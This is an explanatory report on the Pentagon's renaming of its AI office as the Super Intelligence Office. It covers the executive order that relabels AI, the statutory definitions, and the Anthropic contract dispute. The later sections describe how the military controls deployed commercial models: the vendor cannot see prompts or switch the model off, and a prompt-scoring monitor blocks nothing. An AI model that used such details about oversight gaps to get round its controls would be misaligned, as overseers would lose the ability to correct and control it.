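# The Pentagon Super Intelligence Office's "sovereign super intelligence" mission statement and what it says about military AI adoption

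## The statement and the office behind it

The Super Intelligence Office (SIO) is the part of the US Department of Defense that spreads data and artificial intelligence tools across the American military. It supports two large software systems: the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built to combine intelligence feeds and help with targeting and command, and the War Data Platform, the department's shared data system. The office was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until 13 November 2026. Its staff call the department the "Department of War" (DoW), the secondary title that President Donald Trump gave it by executive order in September 2025.

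The Pentagon announced the office's new name in a short press release. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) is a lightly edited version from the same day, and Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) is a repost from 18 November. Most of the release covered a logo, a web address (SI.mil, replacing ai.mil) and new accounts on LinkedIn and X. The more important part was a statement by Cameron Stanley, the head of the office. He called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." He said the office's mission is to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" and so to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain".

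### Five claims

The remark about prototypes and the mission sentence contain five claims between them, and some are much easier to check than others.

- The office is past prototypes. A prototype is a system that engineers build to test an idea, before anyone funds it, supports it and issues it for regular use. Budget lines and systems in daily use bear on this claim.
- The technology is "sovereign". The word means under a state's own control, but Stanley did not say control of what. It could be the models, the computers they run on, the data, or the terms on which a company lets the military use its product. Contracts are the place to look, because the office gets generative models from private firms, Google and xAI among them.
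- The technology is "super intelligence". A presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term for what they had called artificial intelligence. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term marks no technical milestone, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find it "more aspirational than accurate".
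- It will serve every domain, which in military usage means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A list of which forces have which working tools would go most of the way to settling this.
- It will bring decisive superiority. Stanley named no rival, no date and no measure. Trials and the record of operations can show whether AI helps commanders decide well, which is still some way short of showing that it wins wars.

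Stanley put only the claim about prototypes in the past tense, as something the office has already done. The claim could mean that some of the office's tools are in regular use, which is plainly true of Maven. It could also make the stronger point that the office's work as a whole has left the experimental stage, but the office's own people were describing it otherwise not long before. The Department of War's January 2026 release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, included a promise to "unleash experimentation". In its last months as the CDAO, the office still used the word "experimentation" on ai.mil for Agent Network, a flagship project on AI agents for battle management.

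Stanley was blunter before the renaming. At an event reported on by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, he said it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go". Heads of offices rarely volunteer such admissions, so this one probably deserves more weight than the later boast. It fits the weak reading well enough, since an office can have tools in the field and still have far to go. An office that had really stopped experimenting while the technology was moving this fast would be in trouble.

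### The old mission and the new one

The office has had a mission statement for years, so readers can see which words changed. The left column below is from ai.mil before the renaming, and the right column is from the November release.

| | CDAO | SIO |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "accelerating DoW adoption of data, analytics, and artificial intelligence" | "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale" |
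| Reach | "from the boardroom to the battlefield" | "across every domain" |
| Aim | "to enable decision advantage" | "decisive military superiority" |
| Slogan | an "AI-first" warfighting force | an "SI-First" military |

The slogan is a find-and-replace job. The other rows show more of a shift.

The CDAO used to divide its mission into two halves. One was deterrence, which meant giving fighting units the best digital tools. The other was "beating bureaucracy", which meant better software for the department's business functions, for the benefit of "warfighters and taxpayers". The new description drops the business half and mentions only warfighters. Yet two of the office's seven pace-setting projects, which the Pentagon chose in January 2026 to show that it could deliver AI faster, are largely about office work. GenAI.mil is an internal site where staff can use commercial generative models,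 and Enterprise Agents is meant to automate administrative workflows. Nobody has announced an end to either project, and so far there is no sign that the office's work has changed along with its description.

Data and analytics have also dropped out of the task, although the War Data Platform still appears by name among the things the office supports. The omission is odd because the office's own leaders think everything else depends on data. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the AI the department is deploying will succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar point in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that the military services keep their data in silos and will have to open them. The November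 mission sentence therefore leaves out a good part of the office's work.

The largest change is in the aim, which has gone from "decision advantage", a matter of process, to "decisive military superiority", the outcome of a war. Decision advantage means that commanders understand a situation and choose sooner, or better, than their opponents. It could conceivably be measured, for example by timing how long a staff takes to produce a plan and having experts grade the result. An office that supplies software can deliver decision advantage, but it can only contribute to military superiority, which also depends on ships, munitions, training, allies and luck. The tone is not new. "AI Dominance" stood at the top of the old site, and the January release referred to making the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", but this kind of language is now part of the mission itself.

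The November release also has no counterpart to the CDAO's commitment to trust, though it does mention speed. The CDAO had listed speed, focus and trust as the three parts of its approach. Under trust, it promised systems that are "secure and responsible" and described people as "the ultimate decision-makers". The omission is weak evidence of anything, since a release of a few hundred words about a logo and a web address need not restate policy, and dropping a phrase from a website does not repeal any rule.

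The department also promised that existing programs, industry solicitations (formal calls for bids) and partnerships "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner" as it introduces the new name across its computer systems and headquarters over the following weeks. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), from the trade site Military AI, described this as a change of name and not of mission. If the promise holds, the Pentagon's plans for "sovereign Super Intelligence" already existed on 12 November, and they are a better guide to what Stanley meant than the wording of his statement.

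### How the office came about

The Pentagon wanted to get AI past prototypes before the office existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to "develop, mature, and transition artificial intelligence technologies into operational use". The center sat under the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Its first initiatives were mostly for non-combat purposes: predicting when equipment would need repair, disaster relief, the health of troops, and business processes. So when Stanley says that the office has moved beyond prototypes, he is in effect saying that it has finished, or at least made a proper start on, the job its predecessor was given eight years earlier.

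In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the CDAO as the center's successor and had it report directly to her, which was a step up. The new office absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer, and two programs, Maven and Advana, an analytics platform that began as a tool for the department's comptroller. Under a February 2022 memo, the CDAO took charge of data and AI strategy and policy. It was also to remove obstacles to adoption, build shared infrastructure and "selectively scale proven" tools. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reports that the merger was completed later in 2022, when the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data officer's office stopped operating independently.

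The CDAO's results were mixed. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* credits it with an online marketplace for buying AI, a department-wide adoption strategy, and a first usable version of a system that links command and control across all the services. The article also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the CDAO had not properly defined or identified the department's AI workforce, and it describes an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff in 2025.

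On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Stephen Feinberg, placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, so the office no longer answered directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the JAIC, thought that whatever the intention, the forces would conclude, "This isn't a priority." Freedberg's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* reports the same worry among other former officials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues more specifically that AI has reached the stage where the military needs to adopt it at scale, and that putting the office in charge of adoption inside a research directorate encourages everyone to go on treating AI applications "like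 science experiments".

Feinberg took the opposite view, writing that putting research, engineering and deployment under one chief would give the department "a powerful innovation engine". A defense official told DefenseScoop that the change would add no layers of review. In a statement six days after the memo, the CDAO (2025) also said the move would speed up the department's use of AI.

One precedent supports the critics. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, also once reported to the research and engineering chief. Senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence", and Congress eventually required the unit's director by law to report directly to the secretary. But one case is not conclusive, and there seems to have been little neglect in the months that followed.

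In January 2026 Hegseth reorganized the department's technology offices again and issued a six-page AI strategy built around the seven pace-setting projects. The strategy also created new posts in the CDAO. Rob Malpass, the deputy for intelligence, said at a conference covered by AFCEA that his job was created when the strategy was signed. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the JAIC, looked forward to the day when "we stop writing org charts and start writing code". Shanahan liked the logic of the reorganization but told Breaking Defense that he expected friction because the lines between the technology offices had blurred.

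ClearanceJobs reported Stanley's appointment alongside the strategy. His official biography, CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*, says he had spent much of his career getting new equipment to troops quickly. He held two posts in JIEDDO, the Pentagon organization that worked against roadside bombs, and was senior science adviser at US Southern Command. From 2021 to 2022 he ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to get AI algorithms to military users. He was then chief data officer for the under secretary for intelligence and security until 2024, and after that led national security work at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. He has therefore worked on Pentagon AI as a program manager, a policy official and a supplier, and very likely knows the difference between a prototype and a fielded system.

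By then the office had reported to three different levels of the Pentagon, counting its predecessor. According to an account on George Washington University's national security media site, the CDAO's approach and mission had "shape-shifted" several times even before 2026, and its newest managers planned to focus on closer ties with the large AI companies. The November statement therefore follows a series of earlier ones that did not last long.

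### Cheap words and costly acts

An announcement is easy to make. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Observers learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that would be expensive, or at least embarrassing, for someone who did not mean it.

The new name is close to no signal by this standard, though Stanley called it a clear one, because Trump's order required agencies to drop the old term. The Pentagon would have taken "artificial intelligence" out of the office's title that autumn whether or not it had a grand design for AI. The mission sentence is a little more informative. The order did not require the words "sovereign" or "decisive", so somebody in the department presumably chose them. But they were easy to write, and nobody will lose a job over them if the superiority turns out not to be decisive.

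Funding is a firmer commitment than a slogan, because money Congress appropriates for one program is not available for another, and a budget line that recurs each year is harder to abandon. A contract binds both sides and puts in writing who controls what, which the word "sovereign" leaves open. A system in daily use needs training, maintenance and technical support, and people see when it fails.

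Deadlines work in a similar way if outsiders can see them pass. Feinberg's August 2025 memo gave the research and engineering directorate 60 days to deliver an AI strategy with measurable outcomes and named people responsible for each project, and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and Maven. The 60 days ran out in mid-October, and the department published a strategy in January. A draft may well have reached Feinberg on time, but the deadline gives outsiders something to check, whereas the November statement has no dates.

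These measures are all imperfect. Congress may not approve a budget request, and a large user count can include many people who logged in only once. The bigger problem is that some of the most important military uses of AI will be classified, so a lack of public evidence for one of Stanley's claims counts against it less than it would for a civilian agency's claim.

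## What "super intelligence" means in federal documents

In federal agency documents, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The two terms have been interchangeable since 29 September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order binds the departments and agencies that answer to the president, so Congress, the courts, the states and private companies can still write "AI", and mostly do.

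### What the order requires

Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the rule is not retroactive. Statutes keep the wording Congress enacted. Regulations, contracts, grants and presidential actions that predate the order also keep their wording unless an agency or the president amends them.

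A Pentagon memo from December 2026 should therefore refer to SI. The January 2026 AI strategy keeps its title, and a software contract from that spring keeps its clauses about AI. Laws that give duties to a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer still use that job title.

The order applies to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, takes this as an admission that the order may not reach very far. That seems a little harsh, because most executive orders include some version of the phrase. But the law does limit this order, which leaves statutes unchanged, as did Trump's earlier order on the name "Department of War".

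As a result, the same technology goes by two names. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Dickey warns that organizations will see "SI" in federal papers while state laws, contracts, vendor questionnaires and their own policies still use "AI". Wiley expects the new term to spread to solicitations and other procurement documents. A company could then hold an old Pentagon contract for "AI" tools and bid on a new one for "SI" tools while offering the same product.

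### The definition in the statute

The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), rather than a new definition of super intelligence. Congress wrote that definition for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defense authorization act.

The definition covers any machine-based system that works toward goals people have set and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. According to the statute's second sentence, such systems take in information from machines and people, turn it into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

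The definition does not require a system to be good at its task, handle more than one task, or match a person at anything. A spam filter qualifies because somebody has given it the goal of keeping junk out of an inbox, it predicts which messages are junk, and its predictions change what the user sees. A chess program also qualifies. A thermostat arguably meets the first sentence of the definition, since it decides when to run the boiler to reach a temperature that somebody chose, but the second sentence presumably rules it out, because an ordinary thermostat builds no model of the room.

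Congress took most of the wording from a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, before chatbots became popular. The OECD has since added "content" to its list of things an AI system can produce, but Congress has not added it to the statute. The omission probably makes no difference, since a language model predicts the next piece of text and people use its answers as recommendations, but the legislators who defined what is now "super intelligence" were thinking of fairly modest software.

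### The definition inside the mission sentence

Stanley described his office's mission as harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority. Under the legal definition, "Super Intelligence" means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, so the office's stated mission is to use AI for military superiority.

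The promise does not specify which AI. Suppose an Army unit has a program that reads vibration data from helicopter gearboxes and flags the ones likely to fail. Engineers could have built it in 2015 with a few hundred lines of code and a standard statistical method. The program makes predictions for a goal that people set, and those predictions affect the real world when a mechanic replaces a part. Under the order, it is therefore super intelligence, and an officer who relies on it is using SI. The JAIC's early work on predicting repairs also meets the definition.

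The phrase "full power" sets no threshold, so nobody could use it to show that the office had fallen short. Stanley may well have meant the most capable models on the market, and the office does offer its users commercial models of that kind. The claim that the office's technology is "super intelligence" was already true on the day the office opened, which makes it the safest and least informative of Stanley's claims.

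The substitution also helps explain the statement's oddest phrase, "sovereign super intelligence". "Sovereign AI" was a common term in the technology industry well before the order, and governments and chip companies used it to mean AI that a country controls itself. Anyone who wrote "sovereign AI" in a federal press release after 29 September would have had to change it to "sovereign SI". We can't confirm that Stanley's phrase came about this way, but it is a likelier origin than a secret breakthrough.

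### What researchers mean by superintelligence

Researchers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for something that does not yet exist. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard modern definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Reporters immediately noticed that Trump's usage clashed with the established one. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) explained the president's relabeling and the phrase's original meaning to Defense One's readers a week before the order.

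Bostrom's definition has two requirements that the federal one lacks. The system must be much better than people, and it must be better at nearly everything. He illustrated the second requirement with Deep Fritz, a program that could beat almost anyone alive at chess but was not a superintelligence because it could do nothing else. Deep Fritz does meet the definition in Executive Order 14434, which doesn't require that breadth.

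The best models of late 2026 pass the first test in some fields and fail the second. They have solved research problems in mathematics that specialists could not, they write working software far faster than engineers do, and they can answer questions on more subjects than any one person has studied. But they fall short of "virtually all domains" because they are still unreliable judges of which research ideas are worth pursuing, and they can go wrong on long tasks in ways that a careful junior employee would not. Bostrom also described "speed superintelligence", a system that does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Current models are fast enough but can't yet do everything a human mind can. The gap is closing quickly, so this assessment may soon be out of date.

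A third definition comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

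The bill's definition is easier to meet than Bostrom's because a system need only match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. Whether today's best models meet it depends on which people and tasks are chosen for the comparison, so a court would find the question hard to decide.

| System | Executive Order 14434 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts gearbox failures | Yes | No | No |
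| Chess program | Yes | No | No |
| Best general-purpose models of late 2026 | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Hypothetical system far better than people at nearly everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers would read the name of the government's new office as referring to a technology that two members of Congress want to criminalize. Only a space distinguishes the government's term, "super intelligence," from the researchers' term, "superintelligence," and people easily miss the difference. For example, the summary above Dickey's article spells the term as one word, while the order spells it as two.

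Foreign readers may have more trouble with the term than American ones. An analyst in Beijing who doesn't know about the order could take Stanley's sentence as an announcement that the Pentagon has, or expects soon to have, a machine that outthinks people at everything, rather than as a routine statement about military AI. Professional analysts will mostly get this right, but a better-sounding name is an odd reason to introduce ambiguity about military capability.

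### The case for the term, and the complaints

Trump gave his reason at the UN General Assembly a week before he signed the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a related argument that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal, which he wrote with co-authors, started from the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. McCarthy later admitted that he had also wanted to keep the field apart from cybernetics, a rival line of research, so the name was also partly branding.

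Legally, though, the argument is weak because the definition that the order borrows doesn't mention human thinking. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for 2019 has a different, five-part definition of artificial intelligence, one part of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". If the White House objects to that idea, the 2019 act would be a better target than the word "artificial".

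Trump polled his Truth Social followers on the new name, offering "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" but no option to keep the old name. "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation.

Politico saw a different motive. It called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The timing is consistent with that reading, because the signing followed a White House summit with technology executives. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the executives signed a separate accord. Deadline's headline, also on Political Wire, described a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation. Trump posted two pages signed by him and six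 company leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. A friendlier name and a voluntary pledge would both suit an administration that wanted to prevent binding rules.

If the White House wanted to calm people, "superintelligence" was a strange choice. People who fear the technology have used the term for years to describe what frightens them, and Sanders and Casar put it in the title of their bill. Trump said he disliked the sound of "artificial", which requires no strategy and is perhaps the better explanation.

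Experts in Terrill's article find the term more aspirational than accurate. They are right if the word has its research or everyday meaning, since a gearbox monitor excels only at monitoring gearboxes. The administration's reasons for the name don't answer this criticism, because they concern how it sounds rather than what the systems can do. Legally, the government may define the term however it likes, and it has, but the term is accurate only under that definition.

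### Other agencies made the same change

The Pentagon office adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI) after others in the federal government had. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of SI at the UN Security Council on 23 September, before there was an order to use the term, although the meeting was on "artificial intelligence and international security". Wiley noted by 2 October that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, had posted a notice that it was updating its communications. Two days later, Trump announced a new body called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

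*State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal State Department cable that extended the new term beyond letters and websites to emails, speeches and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. Diplomats with "artificial intelligence" in their job titles would therefore have to change them. The Navy told its people to drop the old term in the same week of October, and *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) counts it among the first of the armed services to do so.

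When the Pentagon renamed its AI office on 13 November, the order was 45 days old, and at least one military service and one other cabinet department had issued their own instructions. This record is enough to explain the renaming without assuming any new military technology.

The order accounts for the change from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", but it did not require the Pentagon to drop "Chief Digital" from the office's name. Changing only the required term would have produced the Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office. The simplest explanation is that this name was long and awkward to say. But the new mission description also no longer mentions data and analytics, so it is possible that the department wanted the office to be known for AI alone. If the new name indicates anything about the department's intentions, it does so through the removal of "Digital" rather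 than the addition of "Super".

### Kratsios's deadline

The borrowed definition may be temporary, because the order gave Kratsios 60 days to submit proposed legislation that would define super intelligence in federal law. He also had to address possible changes to the statutory references to AI and recommend any further steps the president might take. The 60 days ended on 28 November.

It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Dickey and Wiley say he had to submit a proposal, but neither mentions a duty to publish it, so one could exist without the public knowing. Outsiders therefore can't tell much from the deadline about how serious the administration is. Even a finished proposal would not change the statute, since only Congress can amend it.

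Wiley's lawyers expect Kratsios to build on his Security Council speech, in which he discussed economic growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness. He also argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation, and described American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity. Those themes do not suggest a capability threshold, and they are compatible with a definition as broad as the current one. An administration that wants credit for leading the world in super intelligence also has little reason to adopt a definition that no American system meets.

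A narrower definition would matter more than the renaming has. Wiley thinks the change could affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the authorizations for standards work and for research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, among other laws. If Congress limited super intelligence to the most capable general-purpose models and then replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term in those laws, research on ordinary machine learning could lose its legal basis, and standards work on simpler systems might have to stop or find another one. Congress could avoid this by keeping both terms and defining SI as a special class of AI, but the order has agencies treat the two as synonyms, and they would have to stop doing so.

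For military systems, the 2019 act has a definition separate from the one in title 15, so Congress would have to amend both. Otherwise, the term would mean one thing in the Pentagon's press releases and another in some of the laws that govern it.

The meaning of the mission sentence would also change, even if no one at the Pentagon edited it. If the threshold were set at today's leading models, the gearbox monitor and much of the military's older image-recognition software would no longer count as super intelligence. Stanley's promise would then cover a small group of commercial models, mostly owned by companies whose leaders signed Trump's two-page document. Bostrom's definition would exclude those models too, leaving the office with no super intelligence to harness.

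## What "sovereign" could mean: contracts and control of suppliers

Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have publicly explained what "sovereign" means in the mission sentence, and the word appears only once in the release that Newsroom America carried. In March 2026, Stanley's superior, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a memo about control over an AI supplier. The main passages that a federal court quoted from it are about backdoors, terms of service and a "hostile" company, and do not mention sovereignty.

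Nvidia, the chip company, did much to popularize the industry phrase "sovereign AI," which it uses for a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. Scholars tend to break the idea into parts. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask whether a country has data centers on its territory, who owns the cloud companies that run them, and who supplies the chips. A country can easily be sovereign in only one of these respects.

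The United States passes all three, although Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. If "sovereign" only meant free of foreign suppliers, the Pentagon would have had little to achieve. But the Pentagon depends on American companies, and business writers also use "sovereign" when discussing that kind of dependence. SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026), for example, is tagged "Vendor Lock-In".

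### Four readings

Stanley's word "sovereign" could refer to at least four kinds of control. One is control of a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

| "Sovereign" means | What that would require | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| American-made | A US company builds the model | True of the known suppliers of generative models |
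| Government-run | The model runs on networks the government controls and the supplier cannot reach | True of Anthropic's Claude on Pentagon systems; unproven but likely for others |
| Free of supplier limits | The contract allows any use that the law allows | Pentagon policy since January 2026; few contracts are public |
| Independent of the supplier | The government owns the weights, or has the right and the means to keep running them | No sign of this for the leading commercial models |

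The evidence supports the first two readings. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting limits set by its suppliers, so if somebody chose "sovereign" with care, they probably meant freedom from those limits. But no official has publicly connected the word to that fight. Independence from suppliers is the most ambitious reading, and for now it is conjecture.

### American models on government networks

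In the summer of 2025 the office, then still the CDAO, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini. The department later added tools from OpenAI and from Starshield, the government arm of SpaceX, according to a headline linked from Bennet's *Defense Leaders Race to Turn Data Surge Into Faster Intelligence* (2026). These companies are all American, but the Pentagon must want more than American-made AI, because it has been trying since March to remove Anthropic's models.

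The best public account of how a commercial model runs on Pentagon systems comes from the lawsuit that followed. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude was authorized for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work.

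Anthropic has almost no control over Claude after handing the model over to the military. It cannot see what the military types into Claude, and it cannot change the model or switch it off. One monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. A deployed model does not change by itself. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations.

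These facts make a good case that Claude was already "sovereign" in the sense of government-run. But the networks depend on commercial cloud companies, so the government can control a system without owning the machines it runs on. Lin's findings also cover only Claude. Other suppliers presumably face similar security rules, but no court has examined their arrangements.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The order is in that month's AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

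AI companies normally sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. Anthropic's policy for defense work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These prohibitions depended on the military keeping its promises, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military was doing.

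Hegseth's clause removes the list and leaves the law as the only limit. Suppose an intelligence unit buys location records from a data broker and wants a model to turn them into profiles of a million Americans. Under Anthropic's policy, that would be a breach of contract even if it were legal. Under the new clause, the unit could go ahead if the department's lawyers concluded it was legal. The clause therefore moves the decision from a company to government lawyers, and the outcome depends largely on how well existing law covers the case.

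The clause has a serious argument behind it. An elected government answers for how the military fights, and a commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will do. A force that uses dozens of AI products could not sensibly plan around a separate list of restrictions for each. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

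The argument against it is that the law was not written for these systems, and that the developer may know better than the buyer where a model fails. A company may also decline the government's business, as Thayer accepts, and the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, as Lin accepted. If the two sides had done no more than that, Anthropic would have lost a contract and few people outside the industry would have noticed.

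It is unclear how many suppliers have accepted the clause. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, but he was bargaining at the time. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If OpenAI did get that layer, the Pentagon will tolerate some supplier control inside the product, as long as the contract leaves the department free to act.

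### The dispute with Anthropic

The argument began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts by email.

Amodei's case was partly technical. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that the law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would betray the company's purpose. Better models would eventually resolve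 the concern about reliability, but not this objection of principle.

The Pentagon's case was about who commands military operations. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over them, and Michael gave two examples of what worried him. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a particular operation, which Michael took as questioning whether it was proper. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone had tried to stop it. The first example is stronger because, although Anthropic was offering flexibility, an exception that depends on a company answering a call is poorly suited to combat.

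Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

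Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The government's measures came quickly:

- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the company received his letter the next day.
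- On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

Within days, other agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and NASA, also cut off at least some access. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic that they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

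The government did not always act like a customer that feared sabotage. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, had begun using Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model.

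### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, both of which let the government exclude a supplier that endangers its information systems. The California case concerned a defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The case in the federal appeals court in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

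Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had spies and terrorists in mind when it first issued instructions for the statute in 2012, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. The government at first suggested that the company could reach into deployed models, then backed away from the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

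She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. In his four-page memo, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The department had also skipped legally required steps. For example, it had to find that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed which milder measures it had considered.

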